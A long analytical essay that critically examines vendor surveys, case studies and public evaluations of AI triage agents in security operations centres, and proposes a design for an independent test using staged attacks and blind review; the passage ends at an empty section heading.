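Rapid7, which sells managed detection and response, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals. It offers the survey for download on its page *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026). In a blog post, Rapid7 reports that 97% of respondents had seen positive outcomes, 98% said AI reduced alert fatigue and 95% said it was helping with staff shortages.

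SOC-CMM, which publishes a model that SOCs use to assess their own maturity, surveyed about 200 SOCs at almost the same time. According to an article on The Hacker News, about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, about 19% reported good value, and the other 71% reported some value or none.

The SANS Institute asked respondents about their use of AI rather than its value. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI, but only 36% had made it a defined part of their SOC's work.

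### How far the answers are compatible

| Survey | Publisher or sponsor | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, February–March 2026 | Rapid7 commissioned it | 500 people, 81% of them security chiefs or managers | 97% report positive outcomes |
| SOC-CMM, January–March 2026 | SOC-CMM | About 200 SOCs | 10% excellent value, 19% good, 71% some or none |
| SANS, published June 2026 | SANS, with security vendors as sponsors | 444 people, with SOC analysts the largest group | 79% use AI, 36% in a defined workflow |

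The Omdia and SOC-CMM results could describe the same SOCs. If 10 out of every 100 got excellent value from AI, 19 got good value, 68 got some and 3 got none, then 97% would have had a positive outcome and 71% would have had some value or none. A tool that saves each analyst ten minutes a day, for example, has a positive outcome, though few people would call its value excellent. The split between 68 and 3 is invented, because the article on The Hacker News gives only the combined figure. If many more than 3% got no value, the surveys would be harder to reconcile.

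The surveys also reached people in different jobs. Security chiefs made up 41% of Omdia's sample and managers of security operations another 40%. Only 3%, or about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders. In the SANS survey, at least 160 of the 444 respondents were SOC analysts or security administrators.

Seniority can change the answers a great deal. In a separate SANS survey of 69 security executives, 59% said management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% in the main survey. The question was not about AI, and the two groups may work for different organisations, but the gap is a good reason to doubt that security chiefs can report how tired their analysts are.

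Rapid7 describes its survey respondents inconsistently on its own pages. In the blog post, it compares executives with "operational security managers" and reports that the executives are 1.6 times as likely to be seriously worried about how AI vendors handle data. On the download page, it compares the executives with "practitioners" and describes the concern as AI governance in general. A reader of the second version would think that the people who investigate alerts are relatively relaxed about AI, although hardly any of them took part in the survey.

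The SANS figures have problems of their own. The question was "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", and it had four possible answers:

- yes (36%);
- no, but we are using these tools (43%);
- no, these tools are prohibited;
- unknown or unsure.

The 79% is the sum of the first two answers. No answer fit a SOC that allowed AI but had not adopted any, so some respondents from such SOCs may have picked the nearest one. "AI/ML" also covers machine learning, which security products used for years before language models. The 79% is therefore a poor estimate of how many SOCs use AI agents.

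Crowley carefully separates using AI from using it well, but the report contains some inconsistencies. It gives a technology satisfaction score of 2.76, against 2.14 for less capable SOCs, but attributes the higher score to SOCs with skilled practitioners in one place and to SOCs that put all their data into the SIEM in another. It also describes the 27-point gap between executives and practitioners as present every year the question was asked, although 2026 was the first year with a dedicated module for executives. SANS promises to release the anonymised responses, which would let others check the results.

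### How one finding acquired a cause

The article on The Hacker News came from Conifers, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. A note at the end identifies it as a contributed piece from one of the site's "valued partners".

Conifers uses SOC-CMM's results to explain why AI has disappointed most SOCs. It argues that these SOCs bought separate AI features inside separate products, so the agent that triages alerts has no record of which rule an engineer silenced last week. Conifers writes that the satisfied 10% are "running AI inside a different architectural structure", in which agents share what they learn across five stages, from threat intelligence to remediation. In May 2026 Conifers launched a platform that connects the same five stages.

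Conifers cites no SOC-CMM figure for that claim. It does quote two breakdowns of the results, but neither one concerns whether a SOC's agents share information:

- Satisfaction was nearly the same at in-house, outsourced and hybrid SOCs.
- About 65% of SOCs used AI off the shelf, 20% customised it and 15% trained their own models. The off-the-shelf group reported the least value.

A SOC may use a model it trained itself for only one stage, or connect all five with a finished product it bought. The second breakdown might also reflect differences in staff more than in software, since a SOC whose engineers can train a model is probably better at most things.

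Conifers treats the first breakdown as proof that the cause is structural, because the same pattern appears in every kind of SOC. But weak products or a lack of experience would also produce that pattern. Use of AI agents had grown by 118% in a year and use of AI co-pilots by 145%. If the samples from both years are comparable and nobody stopped using the tools, more than half of the users in each group had started within the previous year. In its forum thread *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), SOC-CMM itself calls the year's changes "still relatively short term" and does not mention architecture.

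The survey also closed in mid-March, before Conifers launched its platform, so the satisfied 10% were not using the finished product that the article recommends.

More SOCs than a year earlier named a lack of best practices as a problem they face when trying to improve. Conifers takes this to mean that SOCs do not know what to do with the AI they bought. But the question was about improving a SOC in general, so respondents could have been thinking of staffing, procedures or anything else.

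The claim also becomes firmer within the article. In the main text, satisfied SOCs only "tend to" have connected architectures. In the questions and answers at the end, connected architecture is the pattern shared by the satisfied 10% "in the SOC-CMM 2026 data". A reader who starts there would reasonably assume that SOC-CMM had measured this pattern.

Two days later, a Cloud Security Alliance page repeated the diagnosis but changed "some value" to "marginal benefit". SOC-CMM's respondents had not called the benefit marginal, and some may have been fairly pleased. Because the Alliance is a non-profit, a seller's theory about its own market now appeared under a more neutral name.

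A survey result goes against a vendor's interest only if it is about the vendor's own product, which complicates the common practice of trusting vendor research more when its results are bad for the seller. Conifers sells AI, but it uses low satisfaction with AI to argue that customers bought the wrong kind. Dropzone AI's *SANS 2025 AI Survey Report* (2025), a page that offers a SANS survey for download, similarly advertises that satisfaction with AI tools "ranks dead last". In the survey that Crogl commissioned from the Ponemon Institute, 62% of organisations had adopted some form of AI but only 44% of the 649 respondents considered the technology effective by itself, according to CIO Dive. A start-up can use a figure like that against established products.

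### The toll-road operator that triaged 8% of its tickets

In one of the more dramatic success stories, a roadway operator's SOC could triage only 8% of its tickets (incident records) until AI agents raised that to 100%. The website 3L3C has published several versions of the story, some without the operator's name, so it looks like a typical anonymous vendor case study.

3L3C's *Agentic AI in the SOC* identifies the operator as Transurban, which runs toll roads in Australia and North America, and reports that the company built the system itself. 3L3C's *Agentic AI for Threat Triage* adds that Transurban's security team described the work at Black Hat Middle East, a security conference. No seller chose Transurban as an example or wrote up the results, which removes one reason for doubt. But the figures are Transurban's assessment of its own project, and conference speakers usually present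 projects that worked.

The agents also have a narrower job than the headline suggests. One checks that a ticket has the right category and severity, and the other checks the analyst's closing notes against the evidence and the expected steps. If something is missing, the agent returns the ticket to the analyst for correction, then checks it again. The agents cannot close tickets themselves.

The figures in 3L3C's account are:

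- coverage of 100% of incidents;
- 60% less time spent on triage;
- a false-positive rate below 3%;
- 92% accuracy.

The time saving cannot explain the rise in coverage. If each ticket takes 60% less time, the same team can handle 2.5 times as many, which would raise coverage from 8% to 20%. To reach 100%, the team would have had to become more than 12 times as productive. The 8% is probably the share of tickets that people used to triage, and the 100% is probably the share that software now checks. Checking every ticket may be very useful, but it does not mean that someone investigates every incident.

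It is also unclear who judged the accuracy. One version gives 92% without a standard of comparison. In another, 3L3C lists accuracy among the measures a SOC should track, defines it as agreement with a senior analyst's review, and puts 92% beside it. Transurban may have calculated the figure that way, or the writer may have supplied the definition.

The errors matter more than the accuracy. If the accuracy and false-alarm rates are both shares of all tickets, the agents are wrong about 8 tickets in every 100. Fewer than three of those are false alarms, so in at least five the agents overlooked a mistake. The published accounts do not mention this kind of error.

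They also don't count missed attacks, before or after the change, although "Fewer Misses" appears in the headline on 3L3C. If an analyst wrongly concludes that the Toronto login came from the company's VPN but writes a complete, well-organised note saying so, an agent that checks the note may well approve it. A fair comparison would also need to cover similar periods before and after the agents were introduced, but the only date on 3L3C is a rollout in September.

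### Which results get written up

Transurban had no seller to please, but most published case studies come from sellers, who choose the customers and are unlikely to publicise deployments that went badly. In a Security Today article (2026), the technology services company NTT Data reports that an AI product from the start-up Simbian cut its effort per incident by 50–70% and improved its response time by more than half. NTT Data mentions in passing that it chose Simbian "after a false start with another vendor", which it does not name.

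This kind of selection can mislead buyers even if every published number is true. Suppose ten of a seller's 100 customers get excellent value, the same share as in SOC-CMM's survey. The seller can publish ten honest success stories on its website. A buyer who reads them all learns that the product can work very well for some customers, but learns nothing about the other 90.

A case study can also combine several changes, making it hard to see how much the agent contributed. Palo Alto Networks' *Freight company reduces incident resolution to ~1 hour with Cortex XSIAM* describes an unnamed North American company that used to close 10–20% of its incidents each day and now closes 100%. The same page reports that the number of incidents flagged each day fell by a factor of 6.7.

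Suppose the company originally had 670 incidents a day and closed between 67 and 134 of them. Afterwards it had 100 and closed them all. The team may therefore be closing about as many incidents as before, and its closing rate may have improved only because there are fewer to close. Having fewer incidents is valuable if the product grouped duplicates and dropped harmless alerts, but dangerous if some of the missing incidents were attacks. The case study does not report how many were.

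The company's median time to resolve an incident also fell from days or weeks to about an hour. This figure has a similar weakness to the closing rate, though it looks more impressive, because a team that no longer has a backlog will resolve incidents faster whatever tools it uses.

Swimlane is unusually open about what came before AI in its own SOC. It reports that step-by-step automation of triage and case management cut its mean time to resolution from around six hours in 2021 to 30 minutes by 2025, and that it moved on to AI agents only after that. If the agents halved the remaining time, they would save another 15 minutes, compared with about five and a half hours from the earlier automation. A buyer with a six-hour resolution time might get most of the benefit from the older and cheaper technology.

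### What sellers gain

Investors have put a great deal of money into AI for SOCs ("billions of dollars", according to Conifers). A young company has little history to show investors or possible acquirers, so it has to persuade them that the problem is enormous and that customers are already buying. Surveys about overloaded analysts help with the first, and case studies with the second.

Investors repeat the numbers too. The venture capitalist Tunguz, whose firm has invested in Dropzone AI, wrote that the typical SOC receives between 5,000 and 11,000 alerts a day and reviews fewer than 10% of them. The link he gives for the first estimate leads to a page of Google search results.

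Prophet Security, which sells triage agents, has since published a very different figure for the typical SOC. Its *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones pull the mean up to nearly 1,000. At 10 minutes per alert, 100 alerts would take about two analyst shifts, 1,000 would take 21, and 5,000 would take more than 100. Prophet deserves credit for publishing the median, because the mean would have helped it more in selling its product.

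Pricing creates another incentive. Securonix sells a SIEM with AI agents, and BriefGlance's *Securonix's AI Analyst Aims to Remake the Overwhelmed SOC* describes a pricing model tied to the analyst hours the product saves. This model requires somebody to decide how long each alert would have taken without the AI, though it sounds fairer than charging for software that may not help.

Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and the contract assumes that each would take a person 10 minutes. The calculated saving is 167 hours a day. If the contract instead assumes 30 minutes, the figure that Google and Elastic use, the saving rises to 500 hours and the bill could triple for the same work. If analysts would never have opened most of those alerts, most of what the agent did was extra work rather than time saved, though it may still be worth paying for.

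Sponsoring somebody else's survey is a cheaper way to get attention. Several sellers distribute the SANS survey, and each introduces it differently. Swimlane writes in its *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) that the findings "point directly at the gaps that AI-powered automation is built to close". Crowley drew nearly the opposite lesson and attributed the gap between using AI and integrating it to organisation, not technology. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) puts more weight on weak governance and on analysts who trust AI too much, which is closer to the report. Elastic offers its copy through a sign-up form, which gives the company a list of people interested in SOC software.

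### What "independent" means

Rapid7 calls the Omdia survey "independent research" on its download page, where it also discloses that it commissioned the survey. CIO Dive also calls the survey that Crogl commissioned "independent", and Dropzone used the word for the benchmark it supported at the Cloud Security Alliance.

In this sense, "independent" means that another organisation collected the answers, which makes invented or altered results less likely. But the sponsor normally has a say in the subject and can decide which results to advertise. Omdia asked respondents what they expected from providers of AI-enabled managed detection and response, a service that Rapid7 sells, and 86% said such services had a clear advantage over traditional ones. The finding that 41% worried about relying too much on AI is also useful to Rapid7, because it offers human analysts as well as software.

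Research firms can also have several kinds of business with the same vendors. Omdia belongs to Informa TechTarget, which publishes security and technology news sites, including Cybersecurity Dive, CIO Dive and Dark Reading. Cybersecurity Dive's *Context matters when it comes to cybersecurity’s agentic operating model* (2026), about the guidance that AI agents need, is labelled as a sponsored article. So a vendor can commission a survey from one part of the group and buy an article from another. This is not evidence that Omdia changes its results to suit sponsors, but a group that depends on vendors' money has little reason to ask questions that vendors would dislike.

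### How a seller's survey becomes news

In November 2026, the technology news site ITPro published *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), which reports on a survey by Dropzone AI. According to the article, 39% of respondents used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. It also reports that 55% of alerts went uninvestigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert.

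Kelly makes clear that the survey is Dropzone's and that the interviewee, Brett Candon, is a Dropzone vice president. But the article states, without attributing the claim to anyone, that AI "is living up to the promises made by providers". The survey figures measure how many people use AI, not how many attacks it finds or misses, so they do not show this.

These surveys depend on a striking number for their news value, and journalists can misreport it. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) reported that 40% of alerts went uninvestigated in a Prophet Security survey of nearly 300 people. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) put the share at 28% in Prophet's 2026 survey of 250 people. These figures suggest that SOCs were ignoring fewer alerts, but Davison (2026) covered the 2026 survey under the opposite headline, *As AI adoption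 grows, more security alerts are ignored*.

The fall may not be real either, since the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisations. Prophet's 28% and Dropzone's 55% come from the same year, and the two companies sell similar products, so differences in samples and questions can evidently change this figure a lot.

Expert Insights also overstates the danger when its full headline says that many of the ignored alerts "later become incidents". In the survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later turned into a serious incident. That is a share of respondents, not of alerts, and each respondent needed only one such alert to say yes. An organisation that receives the median of 100 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 10,000 a year. If only one of those became a serious incident, its SOC manager would belong to the 60%. Sellers made a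 similar change when they repeated the finding that 73% of practitioners named false positives as a main challenge.

Some coverage is better because it discloses the vendor's interest. TechSpective told readers that Crogl sells an AI platform and that its sponsorship was "worth keeping in mind", though the writer then accepted the results because they matched what practitioners had said for years. Practitioners' reports of overload are a reason to believe that many SOCs have a problem, but they are not enough to confirm that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day.

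Vendors' buying advice also spreads through news coverage. SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) is a short news item, based on a Bleeping Computer report, about a guide for buyers of AI SOC products. Prophet Security wrote the guide with former Gartner analysts. The guide sensibly advises buyers to test whether an agent resists attackers who try to mislead it. But it also recommends combining AI triage with human oversight, which is the arrangement Prophet sells.

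### Gartner's assessments

Many buyers look to Gartner for a more detached opinion. Its annual Hype Cycle places technologies on a curve that rises with early enthusiasm, falls with disappointment and then levels off as people learn what the technology is good for. In June 2026, Gartner put AI SOC agents at the top of the curve, the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", after placing them at the start a year earlier.

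Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) gives the details:

| | AI SOC agents | AI assistants for security |
|---|---|---|
| Position in 2026 | Peak of Inflated Expectations | Falling towards disillusionment |
| Maturity | Embryonic | Adolescent |
| Market penetration | 1–5% | 20–50% |

Gartner's figure of 1–5% is far below the 39% of respondents to Dropzone's own survey who said they used AI for autonomous investigations. People already interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey from a company that sells it. The definitions also differ. Gartner counts stand-alone agents that work across a SOC's tools, and says many features that sellers call agents are really assistants. It warns buyers about this "agent washing" and advises them to run rigorous pilots and pay extra only after measuring an improvement over their own baseline.

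Gartner has also forecast that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028, but that only 15% will see measurable improvements without structured evaluation. This is a prediction, not a measured failure rate. Gartner sells advice to buyers on such decisions, so it too benefits if they feel they need help.

A seller can also use an unfavourable assessment, as Dropzone does with the Hype Cycle. Gartner names Dropzone as an example company in the category, and Dropzone gives away copies of the report. Dropzone's article about the report passes on the warnings fairly and also notes that the agents' rise on the curve reflects attention, not maturity. It then gives buyers a checklist of quality control, transparency, human investigative techniques and context, and describes how Dropzone meets each requirement.

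The same article correctly identifies closing an alert about a real threat as the worst failure of an AI SOC agent, but the checklist for buyers does not include a question about how often this happens.

### Sceptics who also sell

Some of the case against AI triage also comes from companies with products to sell, such as Scanner and the makers of detection platforms.

SANS, which sells training, warns repeatedly in its survey report that analysts need the skill to challenge AI. The report ends with an advertisement for courses, and it includes comments from instructors beside lists of the courses they teach. One instructor, Maxim Deweerdt, argues that the lack of visibility executives complain about is largely a problem with identity systems, which control who can log in to what. Deweerdt proposes training analysts in hybrid identity, and the course listed next to the comment is "Cloud and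 Hybrid Identity Security".

SOC-CMM is less obviously commercial, but it publishes a maturity model and so benefits if SOCs believe they need to mature. Ampcus Cyber's *Unveiling the State of Global SOCs* (2025) reports that the previous edition of its survey had 22 "global support partners" and covered SOCs' interest in certification.

The critics may still be right, including Deweerdt on identity systems, and Prophet may be right that low-severity alerts deserve more attention. But a commercial interest is a reason to check the sample, the question asked and the baseline behind a figure, whichever side the figure supports.

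### The data that only sellers have

Sellers can fairly reply that outsiders have very little data. ALERT-BENCH has only 1,247 alerts, while The Hacker News' *One missed threat per week* (2026), an article in favour of investigating every alert, draws on an analysis of 25 million. Most SOCs will not publish their logs, for good reasons, so a company whose software runs inside hundreds of them can see patterns that no university could.

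The article also argues that if nobody investigates low-severity alerts, nobody finds out how many of them were attacks, and the SOC has no reason to correct the rules that labelled them. On this view, only someone who has investigated all such alerts can say whether ignoring them is safe, so a survey of SOCs that ignore them cannot settle the question.

This is a good argument for using sellers' data, but a weaker one for accepting their conclusions. The seller has the alerts and its own software's verdicts on them, but these don't establish which alerts were attacks. If the software wrongly closes an alert, the seller's records list it as harmless unless the customer later discovers the intrusion and reports it. A larger dataset does not solve this problem. If the software misses the same kind of attack every time, 25 million alerts will contain more of those misses than 1,000 would, and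 the seller's records will count every one as correct.

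## What an independent evaluation would look like

No one can tell from a seller's records which closed alerts belonged to attacks. A good study would therefore hide simulated attacks among a SOC's real alerts, so that the evaluator knows which alerts belong to them, and count how many of these attacks each triage method catches. Much of the method already exists, because laboratories have tested antivirus software and other security products for years.

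### Settling the question first

The evaluators begin by writing down their question, such as "With the same analysts, does this SOC catch more attacks if it repairs its rules, buys the agent or does both?" They also decide how many missed attacks they would tolerate and which measures they will publish. If they choose the measures after seeing the results, they can make an agent that misses attacks look good by reporting its speed.

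Publishing the plan makes it hard to change later. The laboratory MRG Effitas published its plan for a 2026 test of security software six days before testing began, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026). AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, sets rules for such tests. Its members include security companies and test laboratories.

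The plan also has to say how to score inconclusive results and refusals. The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers products that protect AI agents from attackers, but several of its rules suit triage agents too. It puts inconclusive results and the language model's refusals in separate categories. A triage agent that refuses an alert or calls it "uncertain" should pass it to a person, so the study would count such alerts as escalations and include the time they take in the analysts' hours.

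Most SOCs would also need to measure their current work before deploying the agent. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC measure for ten years, and 70% of respondents named it in 2026. The incident count shows how busy a SOC is, but not how many attacks it catches or how long each alert takes.

### Running four arms on the same activity

The study compares four arms: current practice, tuned rules, the agent with the existing rules, and the agent with the tuned rules. Both sets of rules can run on the same logs at once, so every arm covers the same events.

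The SOC's own analysts keep defending the organisation under current practice while the agent runs in shadow mode. In the other three arms, analysts work on copies of the queue, and nobody carries out their decisions. If one of these arms uncovers a real intrusion, the evaluators record the time and tell the SOC immediately.

The copies must leave out the SOC's notes, or the agent could repeat a verdict that an analyst has already written. Analysts rotate between the arms so that no arm gets all the experienced people, and nobody works on the same shift's alerts twice. Each arm has the same limit on analyst hours. Any alert still unopened when the hours run out counts as closed, because unread alerts may be the main weakness of current practice.

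### Staging attacks that nobody expects

Outside testers then attack the organisation at times that neither the analysts nor the vendor knows. A few managers know the schedule, so they can stop anyone from shutting down a factory or calling the police over an exercise. The testers steal fake data that they have planted, and they can undo every change they make.

Public bodies already stage attacks like these. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At both organisations, its testers gained domain-level access, which can give an intruder control of accounts across a network. Only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion. Exercises like these can expose a serious weakness, but two intrusions are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

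Under AMTSO's draft, a test case is normally valid only if the attack would succeed without the product. For a triage study, the testers would first try each attack on a separate copy of the systems. They would also keep attacks that set off no alert, since a tuned rule may have suppressed the alert.

The test set should include harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as an administrator copying a large database at midnight. Otherwise an agent could score well by escalating anything unusual.

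### Judging cases blind

The evaluators know the right answer for every staged attack, but not for the real alerts that arrive alongside them. Experienced reviewers have to judge those alerts without knowing whether a person or the agent triaged them.

Reviewers would recognise an agent's long, neatly formatted report even with the names hidden, so an assistant can copy each decision into the same short form, with only the verdict, the evidence and the time. Two reviewers judge each decision separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

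Reviewers don't need to read every alert. They can concentrate on those where the arms reached different verdicts, and add a random sample of those that every arm closed, because people and software can wrongly close the same alert.

### Reading the results together

Recall counts alerts, so the study also needs to report the share of staged attacks that each arm caught. An arm catches an attack if an analyst receives at least one alert from the attack and recognises what it is. The report should also give the escalation rate, the analyst hours and the cost.

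These invented results for 100 staged attacks show why all four arms are needed. They assume a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day before tuning and 460 afterwards. Analysts cost $60 an hour and take 10 minutes to read an alert, while the agent costs $1 an alert. The agent escalates 10% of its alerts, and analysts check 10% of the ones it closes.

| Arm | Attacks that set off an alert | Attacks caught | Analyst hours a day | Daily cost |
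|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 80 | 55 | 80 | $4,800 |
| Tuned rules | 78 | 74 | 77 | $4,600 |
| Agent | 80 | 70 | 32 | $2,900 |
| Both | 78 | 69 | 15 | $1,300 |

Tuning alone catches 19 more attacks, but a seller that compared only the first and third arms could truthfully report that its agent catches 15 more at a lower cost. Once the SOC has tuned its rules, adding the agent saves $3,300 a day and may miss five more attacks in every 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage those attacks would do and on what else the SOC could do with 62 analyst hours a day. The costs here leave out the engineers' time for tuning and for connecting the agent, which a real study would have to include.

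A gap of five attacks in 100 could also be chance.

### How many attacks the study needs

If an agent misses a share *p* of attacks, the probability that it catches all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that misses none of 30 attacks could therefore have a true miss rate of about 10%. With 300 attacks, the limit is about 1%.

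Even a few misses raise the limit considerably:

| Attacks missed | Upper limit with 30 attacks | With 100 attacks | With 300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 24% | 8% | 2.6% |

Comparing two arms can take many attacks too. Suppose current practice catches 80% of attacks and the agent catches 90%. If each arm faced its own set of attacks, the study would need about 200 per arm, or 800 across all four arms, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the arms all face the same attacks, about 155 in total might be enough for that comparison. This assumes that the agent alone catches 15% of the attacks and current practice alone catches another 5%.

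The formula also assumes the attacks are independent. If the testers write 30 scripts and run ten slight variants of each, an agent that misses one variant will probably miss others. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the 300 attacks provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. ALERT-BENCH is an extreme case of this weakness, since all 225 of its attack alerts come from one campaign.

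Staging 300 attacks would take 150 working days, at half a day each to prepare, run and clean up. The attacks would also be hard to hide in one SOC, because analysts would soon notice several intrusions a day. Ten SOCs could share them over three months, each receiving one every three days.

### Why checking closed alerts is not enough

Many buyers will prefer the cheaper method of having analysts review a sample of the alerts the agent closed. If only one alert in 10,000 relates to an attack, this review reveals almost nothing about missed attacks, because even an agent that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time.

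An auditor who checks 1,000 of that agent's closed alerts has a 90% chance of finding no attacks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 alerts, which would take 5,000 hours at 10 minutes each. A test with 30 staged attacks would expose the same agent at once, because it would miss all of them.

An audit is still worth doing. Reviewers may catch bad reasoning, such as closing an alert because a search returned nothing, before it causes a missed attack. They may also find a kind of intrusion that the testers did not think to stage.

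### MITRE's evaluations

The best-known public tests of security products come from MITRE, a non-profit that does security work for the US government. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its ATT&CK Evaluations run products against simulated attacks by known groups. Most of these products detect attacks on computers and servers, so the tests show how well software raises alerts, not how well anyone triages them.

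MITRE announces in advance which groups' attacks it will imitate, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test". Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that in the 2024 round, sellers also had a day after the detection tests to change their settings and try again. This suits MITRE's aim of helping sellers improve their products, but a buyer learns only how a product performs when its maker has prepared for the attack.

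MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, who pick the measure that suits them. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks was the only company with a perfect score on one measure, according to Techzine. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also advertised 100%, but they counted attack steps that their products had logged without raising an alert.

In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity to its ATT&CK evaluations and began to publish how many alerts each product raised. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates (CyberScoop, *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*). According to Techzine, some vendors chose settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real SOC.

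By 2025 the average detection score was almost 100%. CrowdStrike advertised "100% detection and 100% protection with zero false positives", and Sophos advertised "Zero misses". Yet Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike's product raised a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos's raised hundreds. Sophos's product was also one of three that blocked harmless activity in a false-positive test. A buyer who looked only at the detection scores would think the two products were nearly equal.

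MITRE dropped one of that year's tests, in which an attacker tampered with the system that controls logins, because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. A study of AI triage would have to include such cases, because they are where a SOC most needs good judgement.

Participation in MITRE's evaluations is voluntary, and it fell from about 30 companies in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew in 2025, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other possible reasons. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, admitted that the test may have become too hard and that MITRE had let its annual forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations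 "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part in 2025 and advertised the result.

For the 2026 round, MITRE (2026) promised a single scoring system and "no vendor-controlled results". Those changes address the selective advertising, though sellers can still choose not to take part. MITRE published its last two sets of results in December, so the new ones may appear before the end of 2026.

### Laboratories and testing standards

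Several companies that have taken part in MITRE's tests have joined PIVOT, a new test from SE Labs, a British laboratory. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks among the participants. Testers imitate known attackers and record whether a product detected the attack, stopped it before serious harm, or detected it but let the attacker continue. Testing began in July 2026, and SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

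SE Labs will show its evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before publication. This is a useful check on the lab's conclusions, though both firms also do business with the security industry. PIVOT starts with products that protect individual computers, as SE Labs explains, so its first results will not settle the argument over AI triage.

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tests something a little closer to an analyst's work. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes a 14-stage attack, with every product set to detect the attack but not block it. The test separates activity that raised an alert from activity an analyst could find only by searching. It also includes ordinary administrative work to see which products raise needless alerts.

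AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) says that seven products took part and nine earned certification, so it is unclear how many were tested. AV-Comparatives does not name the products that failed. Palo Alto Networks passed and published a page titled *Cortex XDR is the Only Endpoint Security Market Leader Certified*, but readers cannot tell whether its better-known rivals failed the test or never entered it.

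An independent study of AI triage should name every product it tests and publish every result. AMTSO's rules show how a laboratory can do this without asking each seller to volunteer. A seller that becomes a "participant" makes formal declarations and gains certain rights in return, but the laboratory can also include products from companies that don't participate. AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* records five participants and 19 companies that were only included. Sellers can challenge mistakes during set comment periods but cannot veto the result, and AMTSO then rules on whether the test followed its standard.

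### Tests of AI triage in 2026

ALERT-BENCH and SIABench, both from 2026, are useful tests of AI triage, but they covered language models and agent designs, not the products a SOC can buy.

The methods behind ALERT-BENCH and SIABench would help a larger study. The ALERT-BENCH software also works on the recorded scenarios that Tsegai and colleagues did not use. For the investigation half of SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues reworded public training exercises and renamed their files so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They also ran tests with exercises published after the models' training had ended. Testers who stage attacks in a SOC should take the same care, since an agent that has read about an attack online has an unfair advantage.

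The SANS Institute promised to post the anonymised survey answers at soc-survey.com, and researchers could use them to check, for example, whether analysts and managers at similar SOCs disagree about AI. They could not calculate a miss rate from the answers, because the survey collected opinions and practices, not alerts.

### Practical objections

Few organisations will hand their logs to outsiders, so the evaluators can work inside each SOC under a confidentiality agreement and take away only counts, such as how many attacks each arm caught. A willing organisation can share much more, as the supercomputing centre in Illinois did. SOCs that agree to take part may be better run than average, so the report should describe them well enough for readers to judge how typical they are.

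Products also change every month, and the language model behind an agent can change without the customer noticing. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to record the product version, the model and the settings, and suggests checking the test conditions before and after the test. It also recommends repeating runs where a model's answers vary and reporting the full spread of results. A triage study could run a set of 30 attacks again after each major update, which would reveal a severe decline but not a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%. Some of the 30 should be new each time, because if the agent runs on the seller's computers, the seller has a record of every attack it has investigated.

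A result from a bank may be of little use to a hospital, so it helps to spread 300 attacks over ten SOCs. Each SOC then faces only 30, however, so the upper limit on the miss rate at any one of them is about 10% even if the agent misses nothing. The evaluators should publish the results for each SOC separately. If the agent misses one attack at each of nine SOCs and 12 at the tenth, the average miss rate is 7%, but the rate is about 3% at each of the nine and 40% at the tenth.

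Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results without the seller's permission. These terms are often called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose comparison of database programs in the 1980s displeased Oracle. Before the study starts, an evaluator should get written permission to publish the results, whatever they are. If a seller refuses, the evaluator can report the refusal. Large customers and public agencies are best placed to insist, because they can make permission a condition of buying.

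### What one buyer can do in 30 days

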